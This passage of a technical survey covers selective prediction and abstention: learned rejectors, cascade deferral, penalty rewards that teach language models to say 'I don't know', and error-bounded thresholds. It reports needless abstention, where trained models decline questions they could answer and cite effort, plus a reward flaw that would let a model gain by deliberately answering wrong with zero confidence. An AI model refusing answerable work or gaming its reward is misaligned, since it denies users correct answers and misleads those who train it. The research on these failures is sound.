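In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed learning two functions together, a predictor and a rejector, which can come from different families. According to Mao, they argued that thresholding the predictor's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the best possible classifier.

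Abstaining when confidence falls below a threshold can fail to remove errors. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10. Those below 4 belong to category A, those from 4 to 8 to category B, and those above 8 to A again. The predictor can draw only one dividing line, and its confidence is the distance from that line. The best line is at 4, with A below and B above, which gets every input above 8 wrong. These inputs are the farthest from the line, so raising the threshold removes only correct answers until all the remaining answers are wrong. A rejector with its own line at 8 would remove all the errors by abstaining on the 20% of inputs above it.

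### Losses that training can minimise

The predictor and rejector should together minimise the abstention loss from Chow's model, which is 1 for an error and d for an abstention. Training can't do this directly because a network learns through small changes to its parameters, and most small changes don't turn a wrong answer into a right one or an answer into an abstention. The loss then stays the same, so it doesn't indicate how to improve the parameters. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, which changes gradually as the parameters change.

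Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AbstainGNN*, use a surrogate that follows the work of Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri. Let r be the rejector's output, with the model abstaining when r is zero or less. Let m be the true category's score minus the highest other score, so that m is positive when the prediction is right. In simplified form, the surrogate is

max(1 + (α/2)(r − m), d(1 − βr), 0),

where α and β are positive constants. When the model gives a wrong answer, r is positive and m is not, so the first term is at least 1. When it abstains, the second term is at least d. The surrogate is therefore never lower than the abstention loss, and reducing it lowers a ceiling on the real cost.

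A ceiling alone is not enough, because the model with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the one with the lowest abstention loss. Researchers call a surrogate Bayes-consistent if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimising it also minimises the abstention loss. Mao derives one such surrogate, which Mozannar and Sontag had proposed in 2020, for a classifier with an extra abstain category:

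−ln p_y − (1 − d) ln p₀,

where p_y is the output probability of the true category and p₀ that of abstaining. In effect, each training example carries two labels, its true category with weight 1 and "abstain" with weight 1 − d. For the smudged digit and d = 0.2, the average weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three digits and 0.8 for abstaining. The loss is lowest when the output probabilities are proportional to these weights, which gives 0.39 for "7" and 0.44 for "abstain". The model abstains, as Chow's rule requires when the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the threshold is 80%.

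Models used in practice come from a restricted family H, so Mao proves stronger guarantees, called H-consistency bounds, for a given family. These bounds limit how far the abstention loss can be from the best in the family, based on how close the surrogate loss is to its own best and a correction that depends on the family. Mao extends them to deferral among several experts, such as larger models or people, each with its own cost. Mao also gives cases that favor a separate rejector, in which a classifier with an abstain category needs more complex scoring functions to reach the best solution.

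A developer can train the predictor first, using cross-entropy, and then train the rejector for it. In Mao's experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, this two-stage training consistently beat the leading methods that trained both together. Lin and colleagues also used two stages to train a model that classifies graphs, such as the structures of molecules. At equal rates of abstention, it reduced selective risk by an average of 16.8% on MUTAG, the dataset where it improved most.

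### Is a learned selection signal necessary?

In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2022) took networks trained by methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers and ranked inputs by their highest class probability instead of by the selection signals the networks had learned. This worked better. They concluded that the earlier gains came from classifiers that generalised better, much as Liu and colleagues had suspected, rather than from the new ways of selecting inputs. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) accepts this finding.

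This seems to contradict Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, but their argument matters most for predictors from a limited family, such as the single dividing line, whose confidence can be wrong in ways no threshold can fix. A large image network is much more flexible, and its class probabilities can put the inputs in nearly the right order, which leaves a separate rejector little to add.

A selection head also has few mistakes to learn from, because a large network usually gets nearly all of its training images right. A network's confidence can drop on new images. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a threshold at which the plain network answered 75% of its training images, it answered only 64% of the test images.

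Feng and colleagues trained their networks with abstention losses, so their result does not show that ordinary training is enough. A learned rejector could also still be useful on harder data, such as CIFAR-100, where Rabanser and Papernot's error-predicting networks helped considerably. Developers should probably start with the highest class probability and keep a learned rejector only if it does better on held-out examples. It is most likely to help with small, simple models, such as those usually used as the first stage of a cascade.

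### Training an early stage for its cascade

A small model at the start of a cascade doesn't need to be right on every input, since a stronger model can take over. It does need low confidence on the inputs it gets wrong, so that it passes them on. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, designed a loss called Gatekeeper for this purpose. They start with a small model that has already learned its task and train it further. For each example, the loss is

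- α · (−ln p_y) if the model's prediction is right, and
- (1 − α) · Σ p_c ln(C · p_c) if it is wrong,

where C is the number of categories, p_c is the probability of category c, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

The first line is cross-entropy, which makes right answers more confident. The second applies to wrong answers and measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all categories. With ten categories, a wrong answer at 90% confidence gives 1.76 before weighting, if the other nine share the rest equally. At 30% confidence the value is 0.15, and at 10% it is zero. Cross-entropy would push the model towards the right answer, whereas Gatekeeper only makes it less sure of the wrong one. Examples move between the right and wrong groups as the model changes. After training, the deferral rule is an ordinary threshold on the highest probability or, for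 text, on the average entropy of the tokens. The loss doesn't include the computation needed to run the second model, which the older IDK cascades did take into account.

Rabanser and colleagues tested pairs of image classifiers, of Google's Gemma language models (2 and 7 billion parameters) and of its PaliGemma models for images and text. They measured deferral performance, which is 0 if the small model does no better than chance at choosing which inputs to pass to the large one, and 1 if it passes on all its mistakes before any correct answers. Gatekeeper roughly doubled this score on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. On ARC, a school science test, it raised the score about sevenfold for the easier questions and tenfold for the harder ones. Since the score can't exceed 1, the original small model must have scored at most 0.1 on the harder questions, which is close to random. Telling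 the language model to answer "N" when unsure did not reliably help.

Low values of α improved deferral most, but they consistently made the small image classifiers less accurate over the full range of inputs. High values preserved accuracy, and sometimes raised it slightly, but improved deferral much less. Lower accuracy is harmless on inputs that the small model would pass on anyway, though it matters if the second model is unavailable or if the operator later lowers the threshold to save money.

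Better deferral performance also doesn't guarantee a more accurate cascade, because it is measured relative to what is possible with a given small model. Suppose the second model is right on 90% of inputs, and tuning doubles deferral performance from 0.4 to 0.8 but cuts the small model's accuracy from 80% to 70%. The cascade's accuracy, averaged over all possible shares of inputs passed on, would fall from 86.6% to 85.6%. A developer should therefore choose α by comparing the accuracy of whole cascades at the share of inputs that the second model can handle.

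The comparisons were mostly with a single untuned model, and Rabanser and colleagues assumed that the small model also makes every mistake that the large one makes. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) questions whether confidence tuned with Gatekeeper remains reliable on corrupted inputs, since earlier work on cascades mostly used clean data similar to the training set.

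## Training language models to say "I don't know"

A developer can train a language model to abstain much as they would train a classifier, by penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions. Most language models have instead learned under rules that score the two equally.

### Why language models guess

In most tests of language models, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, and a guess never scores less than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading, in both training and tests, rewards models for inventing facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that use it, including GPQA and SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Kalai and colleagues want to change such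 benchmarks instead of adding new ones. The instructions would state how confident a model should be before it answers, and a model would score best by abstaining whenever its chance of being right fell below that level.

Many models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model answers each training question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) built AbstentionBench, a set of 20 datasets that includes questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) cites it among several studies in which models trained with such rewards abstained less well than the models they started from. The reasoning models often gave a definite answer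 even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AbstentionBench also showed no direct relationship between a model's accuracy and the quality of its abstentions.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models both answered 60% of questions correctly, one with a share of 59% would give wrong answers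 to 23.6% of all questions, and one with a share of 4% would do so for 1.6%. The measure does not count right answers that a model withholds, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score of zero.

Telling a model about the penalty for errors may not be enough to stop it guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with prompts that offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models almost never abstained. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 95% right loses about 4 points per question on average, so it would score higher by always abstaining. On a medical exam, the models never abstained in about 70,000 answers. The harder GPQA questions were the only ones on which some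 models clearly responded to the penalty, with GPT-4o's abstentions rising from 5% to 21%.

### A reward that puts a price on errors

The simplest remedy is to put the penalty into the training reward. A ternary reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected reward of

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

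Abstaining always gives 0, so answering pays only when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 83% at λ = 5, 91% at λ = 10 and 95% at λ = 20. At λ = 0, answering is never worse than abstaining, as under ordinary grading. These thresholds match Chow's rule with d = 1/(1 + λ).

Some developers keep the penalty at 1 and change the reward for abstaining, r, instead. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p exceeds (1 + r)/2. For example, r = 0.3 gives a threshold of 65%, the same as λ = 1.86 in the first version.

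The derivation doesn't guarantee that training will find this policy.

### What happens as the penalty rises

Mohamadi and colleagues call training with the ternary reward "Reinforced Hesitation". They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, using a different penalty for each copy. The table gives the results, in per cent, on 2,538 other problems, each attempted 16 times.

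| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.44 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.05 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.23 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.75 | 4.2 |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers, λ, from 0 to 1 gave the best trade-off, removing about six wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 5 to 10 lost nearly eight right answers for each wrong one removed, which is worthwhile only if an error is about eight times as bad as a right answer is good. Changing λ between 1 and 5 made little difference. In a separate run with one answer per problem, the model trained at λ = 2 scored slightly higher than the one trained at λ = 5, even when the scoring deducted 5 points for each error.

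To see how many abstentions were needless, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how often the λ = 0 model correctly answered the problems that each of the other models usually declined. It got 34% of those declined at λ = 1 right, far below its overall 88.5%, so the λ = 1 model was abstaining on the harder problems. It got 75% of those declined at λ = 10 right. Abstaining on these still made sense under the stated penalty, because 75% is below the 91% threshold, but a user who cared less about errors would have lost many correct answers.

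A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Training at λ = 1 cut wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles but only 10% of easy ones. At λ = 10, the abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% partway through training, then fell back to about 10%. At λ = 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle.

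Some abstentions in the puzzle transcripts were needless. The λ = 0 model solved one puzzle on every attempt, while the λ = 10 model declined it 72% of the time, in one case after following the same reasoning to within a step of the solution. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the stated reason was effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Similar phrases appeared in abstentions that avoided errors and in abstentions on puzzles that less cautious models often solved, so the needless abstentions could not be identified from the stated reason.

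The same small model benefited much less on medical exam questions. Without a penalty it was right only half the time. At λ = 5 it answered only 7% of the questions, but got 87% of those right. At λ = 10 it abstained on 99.6%, which was reasonable because none of the medical models had reached 91% accuracy even on the questions they answered.

An operator might prefer one model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model on MATH, drawing λ at random from the five values in the table for each problem. As the stated penalty increased, the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed λ of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its expected reward depends only on this average, and training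 seems to have stayed close to the simpler solution of ignoring it. For now, an operator who wants several levels of caution from this method needs several models. Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the separately trained models into cascades.

### How training collapses into constant abstention

The model trained at λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle and so scored 0, but the model trained at λ = 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle at the same penalty. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure the "abstention trap" and attributes it to the way training compares responses.

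They used a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model produces a group of responses. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The collapse then proceeds as follows:

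1. Early in training, most of the groups that teach the model anything about abstaining contain only wrong answers and abstentions.
2. In these groups an abstention always beats the average. With λ = 1, seven wrong answers and one abstention, the average is −0.875. The abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38.
3. Training makes "I don't know" more likely. The same parameters handle every question, so it also becomes more likely on questions the model could answer.
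4. The model attempts fewer answers, so it produces fewer right ones to counteract the trend.
5. When every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero, so the group no longer teaches the model anything.

Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question.

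Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull a collapsing model back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Suppose the model answers with probability a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that training adjusts and v₀ is its original value. The reward pushes v up or down with a force of

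a(1 − a) · [(1 + λ)p − λ],

and the penalty for drifting pulls it back with a force of

β · a(1 − a) · (v − v₀),

where β is the penalty's strength. Both forces contain the factor a(1 − a), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Take a model that starts at v = 2, where it answers 88% of questions. When v has fallen to 0 and the model answers half of them, the pull is 0.5β. At v = −7 it answers fewer than one in a thousand and has drifted much further, but the pull is only 0.008β, about sixty times weaker.

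In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires that the model can choose to abstain during training, that answering everything loses points on average, and that the decision to answer depends on features and parameters shared across questions. Suppose λ = 4, and a model is right 95% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.75 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.5. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, but if the model can at first adjust only its general willingness to answer, it gains by answering fewer questions of both kinds. If each question had its own independent setting, training would end close to Chow's rule.

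A developer who watches only the average reward could mistake the collapse into abstention for progress, because the average rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering. The developer therefore has to track coverage, the share of questions the model answers, separately.

GRPO can also cancel the developer's choice of penalty. When a model that almost always abstains answers once in a group of eight attempts, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Training then behaves as if λ were 1 and encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. A developer who set λ = 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, would get wrong answers that the penalty was meant to prevent. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without this division, so their penalties kept their intended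 size.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything lost points. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 held-out questions it could answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so nearly all of these abstentions were unnecessary. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that training on the hard questions made the model abstain on the easy ones.

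In a single run, a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, escaped the trap that Gao and colleagues describe as irreversible. It collapsed by step 10, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then began answering again. Few developers would keep training such a model for that long. The experiments restricted the model's first token to either an answer marker or a refusal marker, so they don't show how models behave when they can phrase a refusal freely.

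### A check before training

Che and colleagues' condition that answering everything must lose points is easy to check in advance, because it holds whenever the model's accuracy is below the threshold λ/(1 + λ). It also helps explain results from other experiments. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical questions with different rewards for abstaining. The table shows their results and some from Mohamadi and colleagues, in per cent.

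| Model and task | Accuracy when always answering | Threshold | Abstentions after training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B, medicine | 47 | 50 | 78 | Jha and colleagues |
| Granite 3.3 2B, medicine | 47 | 65 | 100 | Jha and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B, medicine | 68 | 50 | 16 | Jha and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B, medicine | 68 | 65 | 41 | Jha and colleagues |
| Qwen3 1.7B, medicine | 50 | 67 | 79 | Mohamadi and colleagues |
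| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | 88 | 83 | 13 | Mohamadi and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | 88 | 91 | 34 | Mohamadi and colleagues |

The models with accuracy above the threshold abstained on at most 41% of questions, while three of the four below it abstained on at least 78%. The exception is the MATH model at λ = 10, whose accuracy was only slightly below the threshold. The table is only weak evidence, because Jha and colleagues tested on about 100 questions and abstaining often can be the right policy for a weak model. Still, a developer whose model fails the check could start with a lower penalty or add easier questions.

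Even strong models can fail the check on hard questions. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 public frontier models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience at λ = 1 in 2025.

### Repairs that keep abstention in training

KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one response in a group is right, the question counts as solvable, and both wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer −1. This reward alone still made the model too cautious, so Gao and colleagues added an earlier stage in which half the questions use the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Under the ordinary reward, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on training. When all the questions in the first stage used the ordinary reward, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions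 to reinforce.

The table shows results on Natural Questions, in per cent. The last column is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, which equals the average ternary reward per 100 questions at λ = 1.

| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
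| Llama 3.1 8B | Ternary reward, λ = 1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary reward | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary reward, λ = 1 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 |

KARL recovered many of the right answers that the ternary reward had suppressed, but it also let through more errors. For Llama, KARL is better if an error counts for less than about 1.5 right answers. For Qwen, it is better only if an error counts for less than about 0.75 right answers, so the plain ternary reward scored better at λ = 1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because they use a different reliability score that penalizes abstentions more.

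KARL treats a question as solvable if at least one of the model's attempts is right, which helps to explain the extra errors. A model that is right one time in ten has a 57% chance of producing at least one right answer in eight attempts, and KARL then penalizes it for abstaining. The effective threshold therefore depends on the number of attempts rather than on how serious an error would be, which makes KARL a poor fit for uses where errors are serious.

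Pan and colleagues keep the ternary reward at λ = 1 and correct the advantages afterwards. If a share s of the attempted answers in a group is right, they add 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention. This favours abstaining when every attempt fails and discourages it when every attempt succeeds. Their first version put the correction into the reward, which shifted the group's average and weakened the signal from rare right answers to hard questions. The final version scored better than the plain ternary reward on only 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, using a measure that combines missed and needless abstentions, and each method had only one training run.

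### Learning from examples of refusal

The ternary reward trains the model to decide when to answer, given one fixed penalty for errors. An older approach uses supervised refusal data, which train the model to imitate labelled examples. In R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2024), the developer first asks the model the training questions, keeps the correct answer as the label where the model seems to know it, and substitutes "I don't know" elsewhere. The developer then trains the model on these labels. They reflect what the model knew before this training, and the method does not account for how harmful an error or a needless refusal would be.

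In later comparisons, needless refusals were often the main problem. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with R-Tuning on Natural Questions, then tested it on the harder ARC science questions. It abstained on 87.8% of them, although the original model had answered 81.7% correctly. Pan and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the starting model. R-Tuning was the best method for Qwen3 on two datasets but the weakest for Llama.

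Examples of refusal can still be useful before reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces. On open-ended mathematics, Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained on just 0.03% of problems, and rewarding it for abstaining had no effect. They then replaced a random 30% of the labels in its fine-tuning data with "I don't know" before applying the reward. Abstentions rose to 39%, but compared with the model that skipped this step, right answers fell from 66% to 35% of problems, while wrong answers fell only from 34% to 26%. Basing the labels on the model's actual mistakes gave even worse results, apparently because about 60% of them were then "I don't know".

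Newer methods try to make refusals less wasteful. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) build training data that reflect what a model can and cannot reliably produce, so that the model can withhold part of a response and keep the rest.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way to avoid collapse is to remove abstention from training altogether. The model always answers and also states a confidence s between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold on s later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed such a method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Its reward is

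c − (s − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.1, a wrong answer costs only 0.01. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when s = p, so the reward favours calibrated confidence.

The first term, c, is essential. With the squared term alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and says so has an expected reward of −0.21, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Che and colleagues prove that greater accuracy always increases the expected reward only if the reward for being right has more weight than the confidence term. RLCR gives them equal weight. In this borderline case, the incentive to improve vanishes when an answer has no chance of being right and the model gives it zero confidence.

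Che and colleagues tried a version that gave correctness double weight, using the same mixture of questions that had made the other models stop answering. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read confidence from the model's activations with a simple probe, so the result may not apply to confidence that a model states in words.

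An operator can use one RLCR model for any wrong-answer penalty by changing the confidence threshold. If the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated and its answers were the same, it would make the same decisions about when to answer as the best model trained with a ternary reward. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH. At λ = 1 the results were close, with error rates of 7.4% for RLCR and 6.3% for the ternary reward. At λ = 10 the error rates were also similar, at 2.6% and 2.8%, but RLCR answered only 42.7% of problems correctly, compared with 62.9% for the ternary reward. Many of RLCR's right answers had a stated confidence below the 91% threshold.

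Part of this loss came from the choice of threshold. At a penalty of 10, RLCR scored about 17 points per 100 problems with the 91% threshold. It would have scored about 23 with the 83% threshold, still well below the 35 scored by the model trained at that penalty. An operator should therefore choose the threshold by testing it on labelled examples instead of trusting the model's stated confidence. Moving the threshold from 67% to 83% hardly changed the results, which suggests that the model rarely stated a confidence between those values.

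### Rewarding the right order

A threshold chosen on labelled examples only needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, so training can target that ranking directly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by optimising the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. The method collects the model's responses to several questions, sorts them by stated confidence, and gives more weight to the more confident ones. The model gains a response's weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. For five responses, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, so the penalty for a wrong answer is more than eleven times as large for the most confident response as for the least confident.

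The standard form of this area only penalises errors, so a confident right answer and a lucky guess would earn the same reward. Luo and colleagues also reward right answers. In their tests, this separated the confidence of right and wrong answers more clearly. They report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than with RLCR or ordinary rewards, on both familiar and new tasks. They present their work as the first to align language models with selective prediction, although *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* had already built selective prediction into fine-tuning.

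This reward scores the model across all coverage levels, while an operator will usually use only one. It also inherits a problem that Traub and colleagues criticised, the heavy weight on a few confident errors, and it does not calibrate the stated confidence.

### Stopping midway through reasoning

These methods may spend thousands of tokens on reasoning before the model abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decides during the reasoning whether to continue. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small probe on the model's activations, using complete solutions in which every token is labelled by whether the final answer was right. As the model reasons, the probe estimates after each token the chance that the final answer will be right, and the system stops and abstains as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold r. If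 a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, r is the value of abstaining, for example by handing the problem to a person.

With perfect estimates, this rule never does worse than always finishing. It can do worse than a single check at a later point, because reasoning that looks hopeless sometimes leads to a correct answer. But in all their tests, Davidov and colleagues found that it beat both a check before the first token and a check at a fixed early point. The table shows the percentage of answered problems that the system got right when it abstained on 90% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

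| Model | No abstention | Best earlier check | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16 | 34 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43 | 75 | 91 |

To reach this accuracy, the models gave up most of their right answers. Phi-3-mini answered 10% of problems with 64% accuracy, so it got 6.4% of all problems right, which is 60% fewer than it would have without abstaining. Qwen2.5-Math lost 79% of its right answers. The losses were smaller at lower abstention rates. On the easier GSM8K problems, abstaining on 10% raised accuracy from about 88% to 92%, while the share of all problems answered correctly fell by only about 5 percentage points.

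The system kept 63% to 86% of the computation saved by deciding before the first token when it abstained on 10% of problems, and 92% to 95% when it abstained on 90%. Davidov and colleagues did not compare their rule with a check on the finished answer, which saves no computation but can use the whole solution. That check may still be better for an operator who cares only about errors.

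## Setting the threshold so that errors stay below a limit

Counting errors on a calibration set gives an operator only an estimate of the error rate at a given threshold, and that estimate may be too low by chance. A model that answers 300 labelled questions without a mistake probably still makes some mistakes on others. To promise that the error rate on future answers will stay below a limit, the operator has to include a margin for chance error in the estimate.

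### From a count of errors to an upper bound

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to do this for any trained classifier and any confidence score. The user chooses a limit on selective risk and a small probability δ that the promise may fail. Take one fixed threshold, at which the model answers n calibration examples and gets k of them wrong. If the true selective risk were b, the chance of seeing at most k errors would be

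Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. This chance shrinks as b grows, and the upper bound is the value of b at which it equals δ. The true risk then exceeds the bound for at most a share δ of all possible calibration sets.

With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For 300 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, it is 0.99%. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives 3/n as an approximation at this confidence level, for a fixed acceptance rule with no observed errors. The table shows how many accepted answers are needed to guarantee a given error limit.

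| Limit on selective risk | No errors, 95% confidence | Five errors, 95% confidence | No errors, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 103 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 208 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,049 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 10,500 | 6,905 |

Making the error limit ten times as strict requires about ten times as many accepted answers, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires only 2.3 times as many. A model that answers half its inputs needs twice as many labelled examples as accepted answers.

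The calibration labels also have to be accurate. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) flipped some of these labels at random for Qwen3-4B on ARC questions, with an error limit of 10%. Flipping 5% of the labels cut coverage from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% cut it to 9%. Most of the answers were right, so the random flips mainly marked right answers as wrong, which made the threshold stricter. A grader that tends to mark wrong answers as right would loosen the threshold and could let the error rate exceed the limit.

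### The cost of searching for a threshold

The bound above applies to a threshold fixed in advance. An operator usually wants the lowest threshold that meets the limit, because it gives the highest coverage, and finding it requires testing many candidates on the same examples. If a candidate is too low, its test can still pass it with probability up to δ. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes therefore favours those that passed by luck.

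The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep that number small with a binary search. They sort the calibration examples by confidence and test a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the limit, they try a lower threshold; otherwise they try a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. With m examples this takes about log₂ m tests, rounded up. For 1,000 examples that is ten tests, each at δ = 0.005 instead of 0.05. The bound for 300 accepted answers without an error then rises from 0.99% to 1.75%, and meeting a 1% limit requires 528 error-free answers. An operator who tested 100 thresholds from a preset list would need 757 error-free answers.

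*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the alternative of choosing the threshold on one part of the labelled data and computing the bound on another. The bound then involves only one test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing, but the labels used to choose the threshold can't contribute to the bound.

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's test on CIFAR-10, with a 1% limit and 99.9% confidence, the classifier answered 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. But the bounds printed in their tables are tighter than their formula gives. With the threshold chosen for the 1% limit, the classifier made about 31 errors on 3,900 accepted calibration images, for which the corrected formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the printed 0.99%. The method is sound, but these calibration results don't support a 1% guarantee at that confidence.

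Salem and colleagues' standard method omits the correction and tests each of 100 thresholds at δ = 0.05. Error on the test half exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of 500 random splits of the ARC questions, depending on the model. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a loose bound from a small calibration set, but a loose bound should cause fewer violations. The uncorrected search, together with chance variation in the test half, is a more likely cause. Halving δ for Qwen3-4B cut its violations from 11.0% to 5.4% of splits.

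### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the ranks of scores instead of a count of errors, and it returns a set of possible answers instead of one. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applies the common "split" version to multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. **Score.** For each of m calibration questions, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the correct option little probability.
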